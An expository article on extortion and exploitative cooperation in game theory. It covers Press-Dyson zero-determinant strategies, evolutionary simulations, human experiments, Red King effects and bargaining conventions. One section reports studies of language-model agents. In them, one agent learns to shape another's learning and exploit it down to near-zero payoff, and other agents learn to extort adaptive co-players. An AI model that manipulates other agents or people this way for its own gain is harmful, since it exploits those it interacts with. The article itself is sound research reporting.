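A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so four probabilities describe it completely. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates with probability 1 if the other player has just cooperated and with probability 0 otherwise. The example below is an extortion strategy with a factor of 3.

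| Previous round | Extortioner earned | Victim earned | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let *x* be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run,

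*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 7/11. The victim earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, an average of 41/11, or 3.73. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 10/11 and 30/11, a ratio of one to three.

The ratio is the same for other victims, provided there is any surplus to divide.

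| Victim's behaviour | Extortioner cooperates | Extortioner earns | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% of rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Because the two surpluses rise and fall together, the victim can gain only by making the extortioner gain three times as much. The victim does best by always cooperating. This is a very pure form of exploitative cooperation. The victim's 1.91 satisfies the participation condition, since a player who always defects is sure of at least 1, but the extortioner takes three-quarters of the surplus and the victim earns much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

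### Why the victim cannot change the ratio

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a short proof that compares the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round with its move in the last round, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the last move counts as 1 and the chance of cooperating again is 11/13, a fall of 2/13.

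| Previous round | Change in the extortioner's cooperation | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × victim's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. The victim can influence how often each row occurs but can't change this relation.

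Over the whole game, the changes add up to the extortioner's chance of cooperating at the end minus its chance at the start. That difference is between −1 and 1, so the expected total of the last column is between −26 and 26. Over 1,000 rounds, this averages at most 0.026 per round in either direction, and the limit shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The extortioner's average surplus therefore approaches three times the victim's.

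In their proof, Press and Dyson express the players' long-run payoffs using determinants, numbers calculated from a square table of other numbers. One column of the table depends only on one player's strategy. If that player chooses a strategy that makes this column match another, the determinant is zero, which forces a linear relation between the two payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies.

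A longer memory does not help the victim. Press and Dyson show that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory earns exactly what some memory-one strategy would. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, credits Akin with a later proof that zero-determinant strategies control payoffs even when the other player's strategy depends on more than the previous round.

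The extortioner can choose a larger factor, but the victim then has less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 10, an always-cooperating victim earns 1.31 and the extortioner 4.13. As the factor grows, the victim's payoff falls towards 1, the payoff it would get by always defecting, and the extortioner's rises no higher than 4.33.

Other zero-determinant strategies enforce different relations between the two players' payoffs. A player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, in the order of the tables above, gives the other player an average of exactly 2 whatever that player does. Generous strategies reverse extortion. A generous player's average payoff falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by a multiple of the other player's shortfall, so a generous player never earns more than its partner.

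### Victims that learn and victims that resist

An extortioner earns the most when its victim learns that it does better by cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated victims that changed their strategies in small steps, each of which raised their own payoff. In all ten runs shown, with an extortion factor of 5, the extortioner ended up with its maximum payoff of 3.94 and the victim with 1.59. Chen and Zinger later proved that this happens for a range of payoffs. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended the proof to games in which later payoffs count for less.

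These victims treat the extortioner's strategy as fixed. A victim who thinks the extortioner might change can defect instead. The victim then loses a small surplus and the extortioner loses a larger one, which may persuade the extortioner to accept a lower factor. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the extortioner will never change its strategy, defecting only lowers the victim's payoff.

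The extortioner also has a reason to change strategy. Against a victim who always cooperates, it could earn 5 a round by always defecting, instead of 3.73 by extorting. An extortioner that keeps looking for a better strategy will therefore tend to abandon extortion once it has made the victim cooperate.

### Extortion within one population

An extortion strategy that succeeds becomes more common, so extortioners meet one another more often. When two of them play each other, they eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

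Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund analyzed extortion in the donation game. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an extortion factor of 3, an extortioner earns 2.4 a round against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 0.8. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two extortioners earn 0. Each type therefore spreads when rare, and a population of only these two types settles at one-third extortioners. But this mixture does not last once a defector enters it, because the defector earns 2 on average, compared with 1.6 for everyone else.

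Extortion is therefore not evolutionarily stable, but it can help cooperation get started. The next table adds a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. The table shows the average payoff of the strategy in each row.

| | Against an extortioner | Against win-stay, lose-shift | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
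| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0.31 | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift resists defectors and extortioners once it is common, but it cannot spread among defectors, because it earns −0.5 against them and they earn 0 against each other. Extortioners earn as much as defectors in a population of defectors, so their numbers can rise by chance. Once they are common, win-stay, lose-shift can spread, because it earns 0.31 against them. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, extortioners were never the most common type, but adding them helped populations escape from defection, as did adding tit-for-tat.

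Selection can favour extortion in very small populations, where success depends on earning more than one's few rivals, because an extortioner always earns at least as much as its opponent. When the simulations allowed every memory-one strategy, selection no longer favoured extortion in populations of more than about 10. Adami and Hintze, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), also found that extortion does not prevail in large populations. They considered extortioners that recognise and avoid extorting each other, but expected other strategies to evolve ways around this recognition.

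A computer tournament with 204 strategies shows the same difference between beating opponents and scoring well. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the strategies that won the most matches were often stuck in mutual defection. The strategies with the highest total scores extorted many of the weaker entrants but did not extort one another.

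Whether extortion persists also depends on how players change their strategies. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on networks where each played only with its neighbours. When players copied successful neighbours, extortion usually died out. When they switched to the strategy that would score highest against their current neighbours, extortion persisted, and cooperators survived even when the temptation to defect was strong enough that they would otherwise have died out. Extortioners formed clusters among the defectors, and a player surrounded by extortioners scores highest by cooperating.

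### Extortion between two populations

Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, because extortioners then never play one another. However, they can still gain by defecting once their partners cooperate, so extortion lasts only in a population that changes slowly.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts that each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their own group of symbionts. When both populations evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adapting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Only symbiont mutants that benefited the host could spread, because the host's strategy tied the two payoffs together.

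The simulation shows that such a partnership can evolve without any host planning it, but not that real hosts use extortion. *Paramecium bursaria*, for example, can digest its algae or limit their nitrogen, whereas an extortioner in this game can only withhold cooperation.

### Victims who punish at their own cost

People can resent an unequal split as well as calculate what it pays them. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 German biology students play 60 rounds against computer programs without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which in euros are one-tenth of the numbers used earlier. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two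 were generous. Against all four, people would have earned the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. If its partners had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round, nearly twice what it got.

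Refusing to cooperate worked as costly punishment. When a person cooperated with the strong extortioner 10 percentage points less often, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

The participants may not have had time to learn what paid best. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated as the extortionate ones and rewarded cooperation about as well. More than half the participants also said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. But people were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the program had cooperated in the previous round, and extortioners defect often. Ordinary reciprocity could therefore produce much of the resistance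 even if no one recognised the extortion.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested whether more rounds or more information about the opponent would change the result. In the experiment, 256 students in China played against either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. The researchers told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program.

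Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long games with informed players, where the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In these games, people's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In long games with uninformed players, it fell over time, so more experience alone did not make people give in.

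The informed players may have cared less about fairness from a machine. But they also knew that the program was fixed, so they had no reason to expect better terms from punishing it. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Over the whole game, extortion earned slightly less on average than the 3 points that mutual cooperation gives, although its average reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

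### When one player can replace the other

In both experiments, the extortioner was a program that could not stop extorting. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) tested whether people would extort one another if one of them had more power. In each group, a central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. Twenty-nine of the 46 groups also had a spare partner, who earned nothing while waiting. Every ten rounds, the central player in these groups could swap one active partner for the spare.

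The researchers counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners did and their more cooperative partner still earned more than the less cooperative one. By this test, 13 of the 29 central players who could replace partners were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not.

| Groups in which central players could replace partners | Central player cooperated | Partners cooperated | Central player earned per game | Partners earned per game |
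|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with an extortioner | 37% | 59% | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| 16 without | 52% | 52% | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The power to replace partners made resistance much more expensive. A partner who defected against an ordinary extortioner could still earn 10 cents a round from mutual defection, but a partner who was replaced earned nothing. When a partner had cooperated in half the rounds or fewer, central players replaced them 51% of the time, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. The few who openly resisted an extortioner were usually replaced soon afterwards, and many of those replaced seem to have regretted it. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative partner earned €4.59 in total, compared with €7.53 in the other groups.

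More than half of the central players did not use their power in this way. The extortioners' 27.1 cents was less than the 30 cents that full mutual cooperation would have paid, so extortion was profitable only compared with the imperfect cooperation in the other groups.

### A reward for beating the partner

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, gave both players equal power but varied who could win a bonus for beating their partner. Fifty-one pairs of students played 49 rounds with the same payoffs. In 15 pairs, neither player could win a bonus. In 18, one player chosen at random could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other. In the remaining 18, either player could win it.

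| | No bonus | One player could win it | Either player could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Average earnings per round, before any bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

When there was no bonus, Becks and Milinski found no sign of extortion, and nine players' behaviour resembled a generous strategy. With the bonus, many of the players who came out ahead behaved like extortioners. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative later in the game. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players. The bonus more than made up the difference, since 49 rounds of full cooperation would have paid only €14.70.

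The evidence for extortion here is less direct than in the computer experiments. Becks and Milinski selected possible extortioners partly for having earned at least 10% more than their partners, then tested whether the payoffs fitted the theory. They accept that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The evidence is clearer that rewarding relative success reduced cooperation and made punishment less effective. Competition between groups may have a similar effect. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people elected representatives who induced other groups to contribute to a common target while contributing less themselves.

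### What the victim needs to see

Extortion can also succeed without a bonus if the victim can see how often the other player cooperates. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports an experiment with a trust game. One player, the truster, gains by cooperating only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too. The other player is always tempted to defect, and can extort by cooperating just often enough to keep trusters cooperating. With the payoffs used, that meant more than a quarter of the time.

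Players met a new partner each round. In one version, trusters saw only what their partner had done in the previous round. In the other, they saw how often the partner had cooperated so far. Ten of the 29 potential extortioners in the second version earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid, compared with none of the 27 in the first. When players instead chose their strategies in advance, 17 potential extortioners in the second version and none in the first earned more than that.

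A truster who sees only the last move cannot tell whether a partner cooperates three-quarters of the time or half the time, and so cannot punish a drop from one to the other. The extortioner is then tempted to take more until the truster stops cooperating. If trusters can see a partner's record, they can accept a certain amount of exploitation and refuse any more. Better information for trusters can therefore make extortion last longer, because it limits how much the extortioner takes.

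### A model in which power undermines cooperation

Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion about power. They model it as the ability to give a partner more. In their version of the donation game, both players pay *c* to cooperate, but the powerful one gives a benefit of (1 + *α*)*b* and the weak one gives (1 − *α*)*b*, where *α* measures the inequality. Each player either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Cooperation between them is stable only if the chance of another round, *w*, is high enough:

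*w* > *c* ÷ [(1 − *α*)*b*]

The condition comes from the powerful player, who receives the smaller benefit and so has less to lose if cooperation ends. The table uses *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Inequality *α* | Benefit the powerful player receives | Chance of another round must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 33% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2/3 | 1 | 100%, so cooperation is never stable |

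This does not contradict the experiment with replaceable partners, because being able to replace a partner lets the stronger player demand more cooperation than it returns, while being able to give more does not in this model. When both players cooperate, the stronger one gets the smaller share of the gain. The model also does not allow partial cooperation, so the players cannot settle on unequal terms as an extortioner and its victim do. The model shows that inequality can end a partnership when the stronger player gains too little from it.

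Colnaghi and colleagues also studied the snowdrift game, in which two players need a job done and either can do it alone. Each player would rather do all the work than leave the job undone. When players were fairly unlikely to meet again, selection favoured a strategy that cooperated with equals and stronger players but defected against weaker ones, so the weaker player did the work and the stronger one shared the benefit. Power is more likely to lead to exploitation when the weaker side still gains from working alone.

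### Extortion and learning machines

Language models and other learning programs can be poor victims of extortion when they overlook how their own moves affect their opponent's. *SODE* (2026) paired language-model agents with the four programs from the 2014 experiment. The reasoning model Qwen3 often estimated the chance *p* that its opponent would cooperate, compared the expected payoffs of 3*p* for cooperating and 4*p* + 1 for defecting, and defected. This is correct for a single round. But in a repeated game with an extortioner, *p* depends on the model's own moves and falls to zero if it always defects. The model denies the extortioner a surplus by misjudging its own interests rather than deciding to punish.

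Agents that adapt better are easier to extort. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that trained against varied opponents and learned to adjust to each one during play, which allowed other agents to learn to extort them. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, each shaped the other's behaviour and both became more cooperative. By contrast, two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would end up defecting against each other, because neither adapts to the other.

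A learner can also end up worse off than any victim of a Press-Dyson extortioner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to influence how another learned during repeated games. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. Against an ordinary learner, the influencing agent averaged 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.1. The influencing agent cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady while its opponent kept cooperating, and finally cut back further. The ordinary learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so the relationship fails the participation condition, and it continued because the ordinary learner had not learned to leave.

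Differences in how fast agents learn can also help cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) modelled a population of selfish learners who adjusted their strategies to earn more against the population as a whole. Variation in their learning rates could determine whether they all ended up defecting or reached stable cooperation with nearly the highest possible total payoff.

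## Equal populations that settle into unequal roles

Two groups with the same abilities, payoffs and learning rules can settle into a lasting unequal division, and chance may decide which group gets the larger share. The inequality can last even if neither group sticks to a fixed strategy, as an extortioner does, or has the power to replace its partner.

### An unequal split that enforces itself

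Suppose members of two groups, the Blues and the Greens, meet in pairs to divide 10 units. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Economists call this the Nash demand game. The table shows what the player in each row earns.

| | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
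| **Demand 4** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Demand 5** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Demand 6** | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If every Green demands 5, a Blue does best to demand 5 as well. If every Green demands 6, a Blue does best to demand 4, because a Blue who asks for 5 gets nothing. The Greens then do best to keep demanding 6, because asking for 5 would get them one unit less. The 6–4 convention is therefore self-enforcing, like the 5–5 convention, and both share out all 10 units. The 6–4 convention meets the participation condition as long as no Blue has an outside option worth more than 4.

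A convention fails when enough people depart from it at once. Suppose a share *q* of the Blues start demanding 5. A Green who demands 6 now earns 6(1 − *q*) on average, while a Green who demands 5 always gets 5, so Greens do better by demanding 5 once *q* exceeds one-sixth. The equal convention is slightly harder to upset. If a share *q* of one group starts demanding 6, members of the other group who demand 5 earn 5(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the 4 they could guarantee by demanding 4 only when *q* exceeds one-fifth.

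A population without visible groups can't follow a 6–4 convention, because nobody would know who should ask for 6. In a lecture on these models, the philosopher O'Connor (2025) said that a single population will probably evolve to the equal split and that, less often, it gets stuck in a mixture of high and low demands.

### Classes built on meaningless labels

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates what happens when people can tell two groups apart. Agents divided a pie by demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of it. Each agent remembered what its recent opponents had demanded, assumed the next one would behave like them, and chose the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability, it chose at random instead.

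In the main simulations, 50 agents carried a dark label and 50 a light one. The label did not affect ability or payoffs, but agents remembered it and could treat the two groups differently. Each agent could remember 20 encounters and bargained about once per period. Four runs that started from different random memories ended in four different ways.

| Periods | Within each group | Between the groups |
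|---|---|---|
| 150 | Equal split in both | Equal split |
| 150 | Equal split among dark agents, conflict among light ones | Equal split |
| 225 | Equal split in both | Dark agents get 70%, light agents 30% |
| 260 | Equal split among dark agents, conflict among light ones | Dark agents dominate |

In the third run, light agents submitted because they had learned to expect dark agents to demand 70%, and dark agents demanded 70% because light agents submitted. Light agents did even worse in the fourth run because they also failed to agree among themselves. These runs show that a class system can arise by accident, but they don't show how often that would happen.

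Axtell and colleagues also show that equality eventually wins if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random choices are rare. The tipping points suggest that this is because random choices upset an unequal convention more often than an equal one. With the demands in their model, the unequal convention gives way when 29% of the disadvantaged group demand half, while the equal convention holds until 40% of one group demand 70%.

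But the wait can be extremely long. A population of only 10 agents without labels took about a million periods on average to move from conflict to the equal split when each agent remembered 18 encounters. With labels, class systems lasted too long for the researchers to measure, even with 10 agents in each group and shorter memories. People in human societies don't get a million rounds of bargaining, so an accidental class system may be permanent in practice.

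### When slower evolution wins the better bargain

Besides chance, the speed at which each side evolves can decide which gets the larger share. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) proposed in *The Red King effect* that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism may obtain more of the benefit. Biologists usually expect faster evolution to be an advantage, as when a parasite adapts to its host's defences before the host can respond. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

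A demand game without the demand for 5 shows how this works. Each individual either insists on 6 or concedes and takes 4. If a share *y* of the other population insists, insisting earns 6(1 − *y*) and conceding earns 4, so insisting is better only when *y* is below one-third. Suppose half of each population insists at the start, and one population evolves four times as fast as the other under the replicator dynamics.

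At first, conceders do better than insisters in both populations, so insisters become rarer in both. By the time insisters have fallen to one-third of the fast population, they still make up 48% of the slow one. From then on, insisters do better in the slow population because so many of their partners concede. Conceders still do better in the fast population because nearly half of their partners insist. Eventually the whole slow population insists and the whole fast one concedes.

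The outcome reverses if the two possible demands are 3 and 7. Insisting can now gain more and conceding yields less, so insisting is the better choice as long as fewer than 57% of partners insist.

| | Demands of 4 and 6 | Demands of 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Insisting pays if the share of partners who insist is below | 33% | 57% |
| Both populations begin by moving towards | conceding | insisting |
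| Insisters in the slow population when the fast one reaches the threshold | 48% | 51% |
| Population that gets the larger share | slow | fast |

Evolving faster helps a population when both populations are moving towards insisting, but hurts it when both are moving towards conceding. Speed makes no difference if one population starts above the threshold and the other below it. Bergstrom and Lachmann therefore compared how many of all possible starting mixtures led to each outcome.

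Bergstrom gave a biological example in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002). Some ants protect the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies from parasites in return for a sugary, protein-rich secretion. Whenever some ants evolve to leave in search of better terms, caterpillars that offer more do better. If the ants do not leave, they eventually evolve to accept less. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution for this reason, and said that much more work was needed to learn how important the effect is in real mutualisms.

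Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found a similar pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between two species. The fast-adapting species became highly cooperative, while the slow one gave little in return. They suggest that this helps explain why some microbes living inside hosts seem to gain so little. The result resembles the simulation in which hosts came to extort faster-evolving symbionts. Here too, a host's direct control over its microbes, rather than its slower adaptation, could explain the inequality.

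### What makes a population slow

The original model gave each population a single number for its speed. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) separated four things that could determine that speed: generation time, mutation rate, population size and the strength of selection. In its version, an insister facing a conceder earns 2 and the conceder earns 1. Two insisters earn nothing, and two conceders earn *k* each. Insisting earns more than conceding if the share of partners who insist is below (2 − *k*) ÷ (3 − *k*). This threshold is less than one-half when *k* is above 1, which is also when Bergstrom and Lachmann found that slower evolution helps.

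Veller and colleagues calculated the results for two populations, usually of 50 individuals each, after 50 generations and after 50,000. The short-run results largely matched the original model. In the long run, rare mutations occasionally shifted the populations from one convention to the other, and the advantage reversed.

| | After 50 generations | After 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.5 | Slower side favoured | Faster side favoured |
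| *k* = 0.5 | Faster side favoured | Slower side favoured |

The reversal occurs because a convention can end only if one population first changes against the direction of selection. When *k* is 1.5, insisters lose little by conceding to conceders, so conventions usually end because the insisting population starts to concede. A population under weak selection drifts into conceding more easily, so it loses its favourable position more often. When *k* is 0.5, conventions more often end because the conceding population starts to insist, and a population under weak selection then escapes its unfavourable position more easily.

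Only population size and the strength of selection had much influence in the long run. Shorter generations or more mutations made a population more likely to move into a favourable convention, but also made it more likely to move out, to the same degree. Stronger selection had a lasting effect. For example, with 100 individuals in each population and *k* at 1.5, raising the strength of selection by about 7% in one population increased the ratio of time spent in that population's preferred convention to time spent in the other by 35%.

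If populations are large and selection is strong, the wait for a reversal is too long to matter, so the short-run result holds. To predict which partner in a real mutualism has the advantage, a biologist would therefore need to know the payoffs, why one partner evolves more slowly, and how long the two have been evolving together.

Other changes to the model can reverse its result. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that faster evolution may be an advantage when more than two individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution would be an advantage between pairs. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs and unequal numbers of partners could each switch the advantage from one side to the other.

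### Minorities that learn faster

People can learn at different speeds because their groups differ in size. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a community and people meet at random. Minority members meet someone from the majority in 90% of their encounters, while majority members meet someone from the minority in only 10%, so minority members get nine times as much practice at bargaining with the other group. If early experience teaches both sides to concede, the minority learns to do so first, and the majority then learns that it can insist. Bruner called this the cultural Red King effect in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*.

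The disadvantage arises without prejudice or any difference in ability. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) reports it in simulations of bargaining between members of different groups, where risk aversion strengthens it. This fits the mechanism, since a low demand is the safe choice.

Minorities can also benefit from learning faster. With demands of 3 and 7, a minority would be the first to learn to demand 7. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) found a matching pattern in games where conflict is costly. Majorities gained the advantage when the cost of conflict was high and minorities when it was low, although the result also depended on the groups' relative sizes.

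Stakes can also affect the speed of learning. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how scientists order the names on their papers. In the model, senior researchers who were expected to contribute more also had more to lose if a collaboration failed, so they adapted faster, and the resulting norms could favour their less powerful junior colleagues.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the cultural Red King effect in the laboratory. They divided participants into a minority and a majority and had them play a bargaining game repeatedly. The 14 trials had 112 participants in total. Members of the minority received less than members of the majority, and the difference was statistically significant.

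This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but people who bargain with one another influence one another's behaviour, so the experiment provides closer to 14 independent observations than 112. Laboratory participants also bring ideas about fairness and status that the simulated agents lack. The theory predicts a lower payoff for the minority, but that payoff alone does not establish that faster learning caused it.

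### Identical species on facing lattices

In the demand game, demanding little is the best reply to a high demander. Inequality can also arise in the donation game, where cooperating never benefits the cooperator in a single encounter. In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, Hauert and Szabó (2024) simulated two identical species, each on its own square grid, with one grid directly above the other.

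Each individual plays the donation game with five members of the other species: the one directly opposite and the four nearest neighbours of that opposite member. It competes for space only with its four neighbours on its own grid, and a neighbour that has earned more tends to replace it with a copy of itself. If individuals met at random, cooperation would die out in both species, however large the benefit. On the grids, the outcome depends on the cost-to-benefit ratio, *c* ÷ *b*, and clusters of cooperators can survive if this ratio is low enough.

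| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Benefit per unit of cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.0228 | Less than 44 | Cooperation dies out in both species |
| 0.0022 to 0.0228 | 44 to 460 | Both species cooperate equally often |
| 0.0004 to 0.0022 | 460 to 2,400 | One species cooperates more than the other |
| Below 0.0004 | More than 2,400 | Usually, all of one species cooperates and all of the other defects |

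Just below 0.0022, the species begin to differ in how much they cooperate, and over most of the next range the gap widens as the cost of cooperation falls. Average cooperation across both species stays close to 50%, so one species cooperates more as the other cooperates less, and chance determines which one cooperates more.

Hauert and Szabó trace the gap to a cycle of local invasions. Patches where only one species cooperates spread into patches of mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation spreads into patches of mutual defection, and mutual defection spreads into the one-sided patches. Once one species has more cooperators, an expanding patch of mutual cooperation is more likely to meet defectors of the other species, which widens the gap. As the ratio approaches 0.0004, bursts of mutual defection grow larger and the gap narrows again. Below that ratio, a burst can cover the whole grid, and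 each species then usually ends up with a single strategy.

Suppose that one species cooperates 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a benefit of 500 and a cost of 1. The more cooperative species earns an average of 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 = 99.2 per interaction, and the other earns 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 = 399.8. Both earn far more than the zero they would get from mutual defection, so this is exploitative cooperation. But the exploitation is local and temporary because the patches keep moving, so an individual of the exploited species may well have a generous partner for a time.

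Under complete asymmetry, however, the cooperating species loses a little by cooperating and gets nothing back, so it would do slightly better if all its members defected. It keeps cooperating because no defectors remain for selection to favour, and the model has no mutation to produce new ones. The relationship therefore narrowly fails the participation condition.

All this happens only within a very narrow range of cost-to-benefit ratios. The donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 0.33, about 150 times too high for the asymmetry and 15 times too high for any cooperation on these grids. The exact thresholds are specific to one layout and one level of randomness in who replaces whom. Ratios near 0.002 are perhaps most plausible when a partner gives away a surplus, as when an alga in bright light makes more sugar than it can use.

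### Two learners and a small difference

The players in these models belong to large populations. Fujimoto and Kaneko, in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied just two players who learn from playing each other. Each player's strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after the other has cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other has defected. Unlike in Press and Dyson's simulations, where only the victim learned, both players gradually adjust these probabilities in whatever direction raises their own long-run payoff.

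With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Press and Dyson used, the pair can settle into mutual cooperation, mutual defection or any of a wide range of unequal relationships. In the most unequal one, the exploiter cooperates in a quarter of rounds and earns 3.25, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The other player cooperates in two-thirds of rounds and earns 1.17. The exploiter takes 93% of the surplus over mutual defection, compared with 75% for an extortioner with a factor of 3.

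The exploited player stays in this position because small changes make things worse. The exploiter cooperates three times in eight after the other player has cooperated and never after a defection. If the other player cooperates in a fixed share *y* of rounds, its average payoff is

1 + 0.5*y* − 0.375*y*²

This is 1 if it always defects and 1.125 if it always cooperates, and it peaks at 1.17 when *y* is two-thirds. The exploited player therefore cooperates at the best rate available against this opponent. However, a player that could also remember its own last move would earn 1.25 by alternating between cooperation and defection, so this extreme relationship is stable only because the learners' strategies are so simple.

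Small differences at the start can determine who exploits whom. Fujimoto and Kaneko show four examples in which the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3.25 instead of 3. Player 1 always starts with a 90% chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates and a 10% chance after the other player defects. Player 2 also starts with a 90% chance after cooperation, but its starting chance of cooperating after a defection varies across the examples.

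| Player 2's initial chance of cooperating after a defection | Final relationship |
|---|---|
| 10% | Mutual cooperation |
| 25% | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 65% | Mutual cooperation, after a period in which player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 70% | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

In the second example, both players at first learn to cooperate more. Player 2 then becomes so forgiving that player 1 gains by defecting, and player 2 responds by cooperating even more readily. In the third, the exploitation becomes severe enough that player 2 learns to punish it, which restores cooperation. In the fourth, the punishment goes so far that player 1 ends up as the cooperative one. Someone who saw only the final relationship could not tell which player had started out more forgiving.

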